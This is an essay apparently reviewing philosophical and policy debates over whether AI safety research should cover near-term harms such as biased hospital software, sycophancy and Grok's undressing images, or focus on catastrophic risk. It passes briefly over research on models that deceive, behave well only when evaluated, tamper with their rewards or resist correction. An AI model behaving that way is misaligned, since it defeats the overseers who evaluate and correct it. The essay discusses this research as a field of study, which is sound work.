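This gives a reason that doesn't apply to malaria, but most safety researchers have not built the systems that are hurting people. Goetze treats entanglement as a matter of degree and thinks an employee may have some reason to answer for a company's harms without having caused them. A safety researcher at OpenAI would then have some responsibility for the GPT-4o update, while one at a university would have none for the hospital algorithm.

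A defender could hold researchers responsible for harms that their shared methods contribute to, but this seems to extend responsibility too far. Christiano, for instance, would then share responsibility for the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because he helped develop the technique of training models on people's preferences, and a reward signal based on users' ratings contributed to that sycophancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for the view that people owe care to any child they cause to exist. A landlord who rents a flat to a couple may play some part in the birth of their child, but he is not one of the child's parents.

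Someone who is responsible for a problem doesn't always have to do the work personally. The philosopher David Archard distinguishes an obligation to make sure that somebody brings up a child from an obligation to bring it up oneself. By the same reasoning, xAI has a serious obligation to the women whose photographs Grok altered to undress them, but it can meet that obligation by hiring people who are good at preventing such things, without moving staff from research on catastrophic risk. Similarly, if the researcher who wrote the triage program knows a competent engineer with a free week, she can explain the code to him and pay him for the work.

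If nobody else can repair the program, her duty to do so looks quite strong. Most people think it wrong to break a promise merely because breaking it would do slightly more good, and a duty to repair one's own work seems similar. It would probably outweigh a slight contribution to research on catastrophic risk. But most defenders of special obligations accept that stronger duties can override them, and she could leave the program unrepaired for a week if she were busy stopping the release of a very dangerous model.

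Critics of special obligations also object on behalf of outsiders. A man whose illness has nothing to do with her software may be just as sick as the women, yet he gets less of her help. The usual reply is that she owes the women more without owing him any less. This reply works unless everyone already has a duty to do as much good as possible, in which case any extra help for the women must be taken from someone with a better claim.

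The argument from responsibility is the best of the four, but it mainly concerns developers and the companies that employ them. It gives some safety researchers a reason to work on some near-term harms, and the rest a reason to insist that companies fix the harms they cause.

### Justice

Other writers think near-term harms and catastrophe shouldn't be compared by adding up the damage. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues complain that talk of human annihilation makes bias and invasions of privacy look trivial. They call for attention to "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and object that "ethics is about more than doing the math", though this remark doesn't explain what is wrong with adding up the damage.

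One answer is that people are separate from each other. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) calls this one of the most forceful objections to utilitarianism: by adding everyone's benefits and burdens together, the utilitarian treats them as if they all belonged to a single being. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives the example of a man lying unconscious on a train track. A bystander can stop the train by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers a little late. However many passengers there are, it seems wrong to let the train kill him. Each passenger suffers only their own short delay, so none has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

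Curran then applies this to AI. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research to protect a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 lives in expectation, compared with about ten for the treatment. But if Arthur compares the people one at a time, each patient will die without his help, while the research would improve each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million.

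Many philosophers who are suspicious of adding up harms across people still allow it in some cases. They would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from death, because the two harms are close enough in seriousness. Curran thinks a tiny risk of death is not close enough to near-certain death. In another case, Harry sees a child choking across a road. Crossing carries a very small risk of a fatal accident for him, but most people think he must cross. Curran argues that if Harry may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's large one, millions of people with tiny risks cannot combine theirs against the patients.

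One might reply that the research saves real lives, even if nobody knows whose, and Curran agrees where the risks are independent. If each citizen had a separate chance of dying, about 50 more people would die without the research, and Arthur could cite their deaths when he explained his choice to the patients. With a catastrophic risk, almost certainly nobody dies, but if anyone does, a vast number of people die together. So Arthur doesn't expect to save anyone by funding the research, although the average number of lives saved is 50.

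On this view, the researcher has a strong reason to repair the triage program. Each of the 20,000 women has about a one-in-4,000 chance of dying because of the program, which is 500 times the benefit that Arthur's research would give each citizen. The women's risks are also independent, so some of them will almost certainly die. If the researcher's work would reduce catastrophic risk as little as Arthur's would, she should repair the program, however many people a catastrophe would kill.

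One objection to this is that many safety researchers put the risk of catastrophe far above one in a million. Curran answers that the size of the original risk matters less than how much a given intervention reduces it. That seems right about one donor or one researcher, but it is less convincing about a whole field. If all safety researchers together reduced everyone's chance of dying by one percentage point, each person would gain far more than each woman gains from the repair. Each researcher's share of that reduction might still be tiny, but it would be strange if every one of them had to stop for that reason when together they were doing so much for each person.

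Curran also admits that the argument may prove too much, because it seems to count against much ordinary work to prevent natural disasters. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the moral theories the argument relies on. Curran wants a theory that requires saving the man on the track and at least permits work on catastrophic risk, but suspects that there may not be a consistent one.

The deeper problem for Casper's argument is that none of this favours near-term AI harms in particular. Arthur's ten patients are ill for reasons unrelated to software, and their claims are much stronger than those of women with a one-in-4,000 risk. A researcher who compared claims one at a time might therefore have to leave both the triage program and the catastrophe research to raise money for the patients' treatment. The view gives her a reason to doubt the case for working on catastrophic risk,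 but it doesn't imply that she should work on AI.

The women's case differs from ordinary illness because they are victims of unfair treatment, as a defender of AI justice could point out. But a complaint of unfair treatment is against somebody, here the hospital and whoever sold it the program. Everyone else has a general reason to oppose injustice, which is also common outside AI.

### Identified victims

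Supporters of near-term work often say that it helps real people, whereas the victims of a future catastrophe are hypothetical. Philosophers have long debated a similar contrast between identified and statistical victims. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* gives Jessica McClure as an example of an identified victim. She fell into a Texas well as a child in 1987, and her family received $700,000 in donations. A statistical victim is someone like the person who, judging by traffic records, will be in a serious car accident tomorrow. People give more to rescue an identified victim, and often feel more strongly obliged to, even when the same money would save several statistical ones.

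*In the Original Position We Are All Merely Statistical* (Nowicki, 2025) argues that the preference for helping people we can already identify is unjustified. The original position is a device for choosing moral principles by asking what reasonable people would agree to. In its best-known form, the people choosing don't know who they will turn out to be. One of them might be a disabled child who needs a prosthesis, or someone whose disabling injury safer roads would have prevented. From that position, it is hard to see why the child should come first merely because others can already identify her.

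*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zemeska, 2025) defends a version of the preference. Contractualism is the theory that an act is right if one can justify it to each person it affects. Zemeska argues that only actual people can demand a justification, so the point of view of somebody who certainly exists takes priority over one that may turn out to belong to nobody. On one reading, this favors the women in the triage case. Nobody can name the women who will die, but some almost certainly will, whereas an AI catastrophe may never kill anyone.

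However, that point is about certainty, and it would favour safer roads just as much. If what matters is being able to identify the victim, the argument does little to support near-term research. The repair protects women who have not yet come to the hospital, and nobody can identify them yet, just as nobody can identify the victims of tomorrow's car accidents. The same is true of nearly everyone whom fairness or reliability research would help. Adam Raine was an identified person, but no change to ChatGPT can save him now. Some of the women in Grok's pictures know they are in them, but they most need somebody to take the pictures down.

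Suppose the researcher walks through the waiting room and sees a woman with chest pain whom the program has placed last. The researcher should fetch a nurse at once. If she thinks identified people come first, she should do this before she repairs the program, but that view gives her no reason to choose a career in repairing programs.

### Special expertise

A simpler argument is that safety researchers should address near-term harms because they understand AI. Goetze discusses this as a reason to hold computing professionals responsible, since they are usually in the best position to foresee that a system will cause harm, notice when it does and stop it. Goetze thinks the argument is on the right track but incomplete, because being well placed to help doesn't by itself explain why they should bear the burden. It can seem unfair to give people extra duties merely for being competent.

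The philosopher Simon Keller, writing about what grown children owe their parents, argues that being uniquely able to give someone an important good is itself a reason to give it. Suppose the triage program uses an unusual design that only this researcher understands. She then seems to have a very strong reason to spend the week on it, even if she had no part in building it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Keller's reason is special, or only the general duty to do good applied to the person who can do it most easily. It makes the same point about distance, since a man on the riverbank should save a drowning swimmer, but so should someone miles away who can do it by pressing a button.

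If expertise works like this, how strong a reason it gives depends on who else has it. If the hospital has a fairness engineer who could repair the program in two days, the researcher's expertise gives her almost no reason to do it herself. This situation is common, because most of the people who know the most about biased software work in AI ethics, and catching a deceptive model takes different skills from checking a medical program against patients' records. The skills that would let her repair the triage program also help make her valuable to research on catastrophic risk, so they strengthen her reasons for doing either. Someone who relies on expertise has to compare what she could do in each job and who would replace her, as Casper's first commenter asked.

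Being called a "safety researcher" does not by itself give someone a duty to work on a problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of neighbours who start a reading group and declare that everyone on the west side of town is a member and must attend meetings. The group is a good thing, and a well-read resident could contribute a lot, but it is hard to believe that she therefore has a duty to attend. Similarly, agreeing on a definition of AI safety that includes hiring software would not oblige anyone in the field to work on it.

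### Whether anyone must do the most valuable work

So far, the researcher has needed a reason to work on near-term harms that can compete with the reasons to work on catastrophic risk. That may be too much to ask. Few people choose the most valuable job they could do, and most of us don't think badly of a good nurse who might have saved more lives as an epidemiologist.

According to a simple form of consequentialism, the right act is always the one with the best results. If a researcher can do slightly more good by working on catastrophic risk, she should do that. By the same reasoning, a nurse should probably retrain for work that does more good. Many philosophers reject this view. Samuel Scheffler argues that people may give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. Curran makes the related point that even if an act would be best, it doesn't follow that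 anyone must do it. If they are right, a researcher who cares about fairness in medicine may spend her career on it, even if she believes that work on catastrophic risk would do more good.

These permissions have limits. Harry may not let the child choke to spare himself a very small risk, and a researcher could hardly leave five women to die because she finds hospital software dull. The permissions also depend on how much the person would otherwise have to give up. Someone who would enjoy two jobs equally, with the same salary and in the same city, loses nothing by taking the more valuable one, so it is harder to see what would entitle her to do less good. In practice, people are seldom indifferent between two jobs. They do better work on problems they care about, and spending years on something else can be a real sacrifice.

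Whether she ought to make the repair therefore depends partly on how long it takes. If it takes a week, she gives up little, and most people who are not strict consequentialists will think she ought to do it whoever built the program. If it takes a year, a researcher who didn't build the program may reasonably decline, but its author would still owe an explanation for declining and should at least try to find someone else to do it. If it would take the rest of her career, even the author has probably done enough once she has warned the hospital and helped it switch the program off. A researcher may still choose to spend her career on such repairs, but she can't criticise her colleagues for choosing otherwise.

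Some people have voluntarily given up part of this freedom. Many safety researchers came to the field through effective altruism because they wanted to do as much good as they could with their careers. It is fair to ask them whether near-term work meets that standard, though they set it themselves and may relax it. A foundation, by contrast, has no career of its own and usually gives away money for other people's benefit, so it can't justify a less valuable grant by saying that it finds the subject more fulfilling.

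## Whether near-term harms belong to AI safety by definition

Casper's argument from intrinsic importance lacks a premise about what "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, defend a broad definition of the field that would supply this premise. They care less about how people use the term "AI safety" than about how people ought to use it.

### Three definitions

Under one proposed definition, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harm can be large or small, and the system need not exist yet. Harm that a company causes while building a system, such as harm to the workers who process its training data, also counts. Research on bias, misuse, unreliability and users' wellbeing therefore qualifies.

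The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it in a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which describes the AI safety problem as the danger that very advanced systems will threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. They also find it in an introduction to the subject by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo wrote about "AGI safety" (AGI means AI with general intelligence), which they take to mean the whole field, but he could equally have meant the part of it he worked on.

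Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between manifest and operative concepts to explain why the field's practice is narrower than its stated definitions. People's manifest concept is the one they think they are applying, while their operative concept is the one that guides them in practice.

The Engineering Conception defines AI safety by its methods instead of by the harms it studies. Safety engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. On this view, research belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies such methods to AI.

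The three definitions sort research projects differently:

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the bias from the hospital algorithm | In | Out, or marginal | In, if it uses engineering methods |
| Asking whether intelligent machines would seek power | In | In | Out |
| Making a model harder to trick with altered inputs | In | In only with a link to catastrophe | In |
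| Designing a licence scheme for very large models | In | In, if catastrophe is the reason | Out |
| Working out what the hospital owes patients it passed over | Out | Out | Out |

### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering. They decide what a concept is for, then look for the version that best serves that purpose. They want the concept of AI safety to explain what unites the field's central research and to help reduce the harms that AI causes.

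That research is varied. One person writes philosophy about whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and another writes software that flags unusual inputs. Both are trying to prevent harm from AI, but their work seems to have little else in common. The Engineering Conception excludes the philosopher. The Catastrophic Conception, they argue, arbitrarily excludes a lot of technical work, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to ordinary harms as much as to disasters. For example, a language model writes both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained such things. A definition broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and they doubt that anything would unite the resulting field.

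A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can fairly reply that someone who experiments on today's models to prevent a later catastrophe is working on that catastrophe, just as a cancer researcher who experiments on mice is working on human cancer rather than veterinary medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this relies on an extra assumption, that the lessons will carry over to future systems. If two teams ran much the same experiment, only the team that already accepted the assumption could call its work AI safety, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard as gatekeeping.

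But their own definition also depends on people's aims. By their account, someone who makes an image classifier more robust only to get a higher score is not doing AI safety, while a colleague who does the same work to prevent car crashes is. Their definition is much broader, though, since most researchers can honestly name some harm that their work might reduce.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. In the first, researchers rank projects only by how much harm from AI they can expect to prevent, and governments consult experts according to their knowledge of how to prevent it. The second community does the same but counts only catastrophic harms from future systems. The third counts all harms but accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because the others rule out some good projects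 before anyone considers them. They add that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of the products they already sell.

In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison, the first community does better largely because of how they describe it. A community that ranks every project by the harm it should prevent will do better than one that ignores some projects. But people who adopt a broad definition may still rank projects badly, or fund whatever is fashionable. The comparison also covers only one field. If AI ethics researchers are already working on bias, two specialised fields might prevent as much harm as one large one, just as heart surgeons can leave broken legs to other doctors without harming patients. So the argument needs evidence that separate fields prevent less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to similarities between ordinary and catastrophic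 risks, and suggest that researchers with broader social expertise would have new ideas about both. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

They also answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They say catastrophic risk would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if work on it prevented more harm than the alternatives, which they doubt. Many safety researchers expect that it would, and can accept the definition anyway. These researchers should be more concerned about how a mixed field would make the comparison in practice. Curran and a utilitarian could agree on every fact about Arthur's choice between ten patients and a tiny reduction in catastrophic risk, and still disagree about which project had more merit.

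Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that research on social harms should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals as research on catastrophic harms. They also conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should be open to proposals that never mention catastrophe.

### What the broad definition leaves out

Someone might object that the Safety Conception covers everything anyone could dislike about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that much work on AI and values has little to do with reducing harm. The hospital algorithm can illustrate most of their examples.

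A private company's formula helped decide which patients got extra nursing. Even if the formula had harmed nobody, one could ask what entitled the company to that much power over patients, which is a question about legitimacy. A patient might also want an explanation of her score in order to challenge it. An explanation good enough for her appeal may be useless to an engineer who wants to improve the formula, so research on such explanations doesn't necessarily aim to reduce harm.

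Justice for people who have already been harmed is also mostly outside AI safety. A lawyer who seeks compensation for the Black patients whom the program passed over can't undo their year without extra care. The threat of paying compensation might make the next company more careful, and studying that effect would count as AI safety. But the lawyer mainly wants to get the patients what they are owed. The apologies and amends that Goetze thinks developers owe to people their systems have hurt would be outside the field for the same reason.

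Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude research that questions the assumptions of safety work. Safety researchers usually assume that some outcome is harmful and that they could measure it with enough information, but some scholars of fairness doubt that fairness can be measured this way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on using AI to improve life too, for example through new forms of political representation.

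A large part of AI ethics would therefore remain a separate subject even if everyone adopted the broad definition, although the fields could still cooperate, since a project can belong to more than one. A scholar who objects to the hospital algorithm mainly because it was unjust may not want her work to be counted as AI safety to the extent that it reduces harm.

### Christiano's case for clear labels

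Christiano wants to keep "alignment", the term for his own research, narrow. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he expects that solving alignment would let developers decide whether their systems produce sexual content or comment on politics. He has opinions about those decisions, but doesn't think it is an alignment researcher's job to promote them. The only decision he wants to push for is not deploying systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He estimates the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10 to 20 percent, and thinks it could be very bad if people confused efforts to prevent one with a company's content policy.

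The comments on his post give some evidence that this was already happening. One reader described the backlash after Stability AI retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on data without sexual images, and mentioned someone who had bought a powerful computer to train their own version. Another complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano answered that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT. These few comments show that the confusion existed, but not how common it was.

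In his exchange with Casper, Christiano gave another reason for clear labels. His group was working on a kind of anomaly detection meant to catch a model that says what a human would say instead of what is true, or one that behaves well only because it knows it is being evaluated. Someone who heard "anomaly detection" might think of a self-driving car that meets something strange on the road. As research on cars, the project would look absurdly roundabout, because the obvious approach is to find out which failures matter most and fix those. Christiano feared that trying to satisfy a reviewer who judged it that way would push his research in a bad direction. He also thought it would be somewhat dishonest to benefit if people supported the work because they wanted safer cars.

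Casper expected a good detection method to help with cars as well, but Christiano could accept this and still want people to know what he was trying to do. His point seems right about the names of research programmes, but it doesn't show that the whole field should have a narrow name. A doctor who studies one rare disease can say so without denying that her colleagues practise medicine. A broad field name makes it harder to explain specialised work to outsiders, who may know only that name.

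Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further than this compromise allows, saying that their arguments apply to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. A reader of Casper's post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a reason to want one. Researchers who study how to detect deception in future systems have to imagine capabilities that nobody has built, which the reader thought would be hard in a field organised around current applications. The reader also wanted the two communities to respect each other, and Casper had no disagreement with any of this.

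### How "safety" acquired more meanings

Each side sometimes writes as though the other had stretched the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that both sides have stretched it. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept can creep horizontally, to cover new kinds of thing, or vertically, to cover milder cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. It later spread horizontally to adults at work and to messages online, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

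Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind the standards for things like cars and industrial control systems. Under its dominant definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant injury, death or severe psychological damage.

They find that "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to cover both systemic injustices, such as discrimination in hiring and damage to democracy, and existential risk. It has also crept vertically, from psychological trauma to emotional wellbeing in general, including loneliness and dependence on chatbots. They think changes in the technology explain much of this expansion. A nuclear plant's control system had fixed rules and a limited set of ways to fail, whereas a chatbot can adapt its replies to each user's weaknesses.

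Their claim about existential risk seems overstated. If a machine killed everyone, that would be harm to human health on any definition. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. That is true, but many safety researchers worry first about people dying. The older definition also divides near-term harms unexpectedly. It plainly covers the errors of ChatGPT Health, because patients could die. It also covers the hospital algorithm, usually called a bias case, because the algorithm affected sick people's care, but it does not cover a program that turns down qualified women for office jobs.

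Fearnley and Habli list two benefits of the wider meaning. Risk managers who look for more kinds of harm better understand how risks interact and what trade-offs people make. The wider meaning can also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" can mean many things, whoever makes the case has to state which harms they considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This second benefit is less certain, because people who use a vague word often feel no need to explain it.

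One objection to a broad definition of AI safety is that it covers too much. After the UK's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli add that the broad definition has helped divide the field into factions, some of which resent the inclusion of injustice and others the inclusion of existential risk. It can also make progress harder to measure. If "safety" includes every good property of a model, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as a safety advance, which critics call safetywashing. Companies can apparently misuse a narrow definition too, by talking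 about remote catastrophes to avoid regulation now, a tactic for which Harding and Kirk-Giannini used a similar term.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether expanding the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall. They warn that the word will become useless if everything is a safety issue, and that the traditional meaning is too narrow to cover some real harms of AI. They ask researchers and policymakers to be explicit about which meaning they intend. Doing so would have helped Christiano and Casper, but it doesn't settle which meaning a conference or funder should adopt.

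### What researchers publish as safety

One argument for counting near-term harms as part of AI safety is that safety researchers already study ordinary problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and followed references from eleven influential papers. They narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers and sorted these into eight groups by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group, on noise and outliers, dealt with errors that happen when data are corrupted or unusual. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the papers about existential risk, along with others on machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

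Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural continuation of older safety engineering and should welcome people with many motives. They argue that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of extinction. Christiano had the reverse of this last worry: he feared that people who disliked cautious chatbots would reject work on catastrophe. Both worries could be right, and a literature review can't test either.

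The review's findings partly reflect its search terms, which included every word beginning with "robust" and so brought in papers about noisy data. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both of these last two limitations. Still, the review shows that many people have long published work on ordinary failures as safety research, so the Catastrophic Conception describes the published field poorly.

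*Whose Safety?* counts a different set of papers and objects to a different exclusion. It argues that AI cannot be safe while anti-Blackness, the devaluing of Black people and their lives, goes unaddressed. Its theory comes from Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as though he were humanity in general. If that is right, people who say they are protecting humanity may overlook everyone else and classify a disaster for Black communities as mere bias.

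To test this, the study used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models first picked out likely safety and ethics papers, then confirmed them in a second pass and recorded their methods, the harms they mentioned and how they treated race. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers to 6.4 percent, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 percent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

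The zero is less striking than it looks because the study deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, taken from the policies of leading AI companies. Its rules assigned papers on social bias in language models to ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a problem for the most advanced systems, so most papers about racism in chatbots could not count as safety papers. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that this makes part of the result true by construction, and adds measures that rely less on the rule. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers.

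Those figures are better evidence that the two literatures are separate. Some of the 254 papers are about harm that safety measures caused. For example, toxic-language filters can work badly for speakers of African American English. Such a filter is a defective safety measure even under a fairly narrow definition of safety, yet the researchers presented these findings as ethics.

The study's explanation is harder to establish. It concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. But its own count found very few safety papers about catastrophe either, so concern for catastrophe can't explain why most of the others leave out race. The papers' methods may explain more. Nearly 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated scores, and only about 1 percent study people. Researchers who seldom study people will miss many harms to them,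 regardless of which group is harmed.

Both surveys describe their subject as AI safety research, but much of what they find depends on how they define it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count robustness to noisy data as safety, and it is their largest category. *Whose Safety?* puts the robustness of ordinary systems in a separate class, and finds that 72 percent of safety papers concern the inner workings of models, attacks that expose their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended.

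A second 2026 paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues), argues on engineering grounds for including near-term harms in AI safety. It compares AI with disasters such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Kroll and colleagues treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, their incentives and the organisations around them. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. In the hospital case, the program predicted costs as intended and its developers were worried about bias, but they did not see that using cost as a stand-in for illness would hide it. Kroll and colleagues see this as a failure to perceive risk, of the same general kind as NASA's failure to act on what some of its engineers knew about the shuttle's seals.

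This is a good reason to call the hospital algorithm a safety problem without stretching the word. But Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract from risks in real systems. That fits badly with their own examples. They complain that organisations often wait for a disaster before taking precautions, and safety engineers routinely study accidents that have not happened yet. Their approach would also suit the Medicare breach, which involved a company's testing and reporting as well as its agent's behaviour. A systems engineer could study that case and then ask what a more capable agent would have done.

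### Definitions in government and industry

Official definitions can change what an institution works on. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

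Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focused on". That is hard to reconcile with the original remit. When the institute opened in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore all the risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, as The Independent recalled. An official description quoted by Fearnley and Habli also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects the institute might examine. Kyle may still have been right about the daily work, since an institute can do little work on a subject that is in its remit.

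The change didn't separate near-term harms from catastrophic ones. The institute acquired a new criminal misuse team, which would look for ways to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, a harm that is already happening. Kyle also said that the institute would consider risks from the models themselves. He dropped bias and kept crime, a choice that doesn't follow from any of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three definitions. He didn't claim that bias was unimportant, and he told Parliament that his department was dealing with it through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination.

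The AI Security Institute kept studying some subjects less obviously related to security after its name change. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, notes early signs that AI affects users emotionally, and that over a third of British people have used it for emotional support or social interaction. In April 2026 the institute published research on how the wording of a question affects a chatbot's sycophancy. The only apparent reason to treat sycophancy as a security issue but not discrimination is that a minister had publicly excluded discrimination.

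American policymakers have also used "safety" in incompatible ways. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included discrimination under safety, with SB 1047, a California bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy one document and fail the other. Wang calls safety a boundary object, an idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it means. Vice President Kamala Harris used this flexibility at the 2023 summit when she asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

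How a company defines AI safety can determine when it has to act. Leading developers publish frameworks that require extra safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. According to *Whose Safety?*, most of these frameworks cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but racial discrimination does not trigger their safeguards. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. If another company found that its model gave Black users worse advice about housing, its safety framework would probably not require a response, though the law or its own staff might.

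### Whether a definition can settle priorities

Whether a problem counts as AI safety by definition is a poor guide to its priority. An AI system harmed the customer who lost a place in a gym class, so research to prevent such harm is AI safety under the Safety Conception, but almost nobody would make it a top priority. Compensating the patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over is outside all three definitions, yet it may be the most urgent matter for a patient who is still sick.

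Casper's claim that near-term harms are AI safety issues is therefore correct under a reasonable definition, but it supports his case less than he might hope because people can accept it without prioritizing those harms. His first commenter and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum both accepted it and still ranked near-term harms lower. Christiano could also accept it without changing his research.

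The definition of AI safety affects who has to justify what. Suppose a foundation that funds AI safety receives two applications, one to test hospital software for bias and one to detect deceptive models. If its staff hold the Catastrophic Conception, they may reject the first without reading it. If they hold the Safety Conception, they have to compare the two. They might still choose the second, and the broad definition would then only have added the time spent comparing them. But if the hospital project was better, the narrow definition would have led them to miss it.

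Reviewing thousands of applications takes a lot of time, so a small foundation may sensibly specialise. It can do so without defining AI safety. It can say that it funds work on catastrophic risk because it thinks its money does the most good there, and leave other people free to call their work AI safety. An applicant who disagrees can then dispute the foundation's estimate of what each project would achieve, which is more useful than arguing about whether hospital software belongs to the field.

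## How importance, tractability and neglectedness are combined

Effective altruists often use the ITN framework (importance, tractability and neglectedness) to estimate marginal value, the good that one more person or dollar would do given what others already spend. Casper's first commenter applied this framework to near-term work. Some people use it as a checklist, while others put a number on each factor and multiply them to get the marginal value.

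### How the framework developed

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, first looked for the best charities, then for the best projects, and by May 2013 had decided to look for the best causes instead (GiveWell, 2013). Its staff had found it hard to judge a project without knowing who else paid for similar work. GiveWell roughly defined a cause as a set of problems where the people and organisations involved are likely to deal with each other, and where judging them takes overlapping knowledge. Staff planned to ask what each problem was, what might help and who was already working on it, and to spend about 20 hours on a first look.

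According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *ITN framework*, the framework was developed by Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (May 2014), he listed importance, tractability and crowdedness as criteria for choosing political causes. He thought he could tell an enormously important cause from a reasonably important one, but could say little more with confidence. He also saw that the criteria overlapped, because judging how good a victory would be requires some idea of which victories are possible, and gaps in existing efforts give a newcomer more hope of changing things. He therefore looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did relatively well on the other two, rather than multiplying the three together.

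In December 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a formula in a different way. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), he estimated the benefit of spending an extra dollar on a research problem now instead of a year later. In his simplest model, the dollar adds k/z to the chance of a solution this year, where z is all the money spent so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the expected benefit is kB/z. B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness.

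Cotton-Barratt wrote, "We did not set out to reproduce the three-factor model", and he took the match as some evidence for that model. But the match depends on his assumption that an extra dollar achieves less as spending grows. He defends this assumption in other essays, with examples and some theory about how diminishing returns arise, and summarises those essays in an overview of the series.

### The formula

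The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised a numerical version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, and defines them so that their units fit together:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
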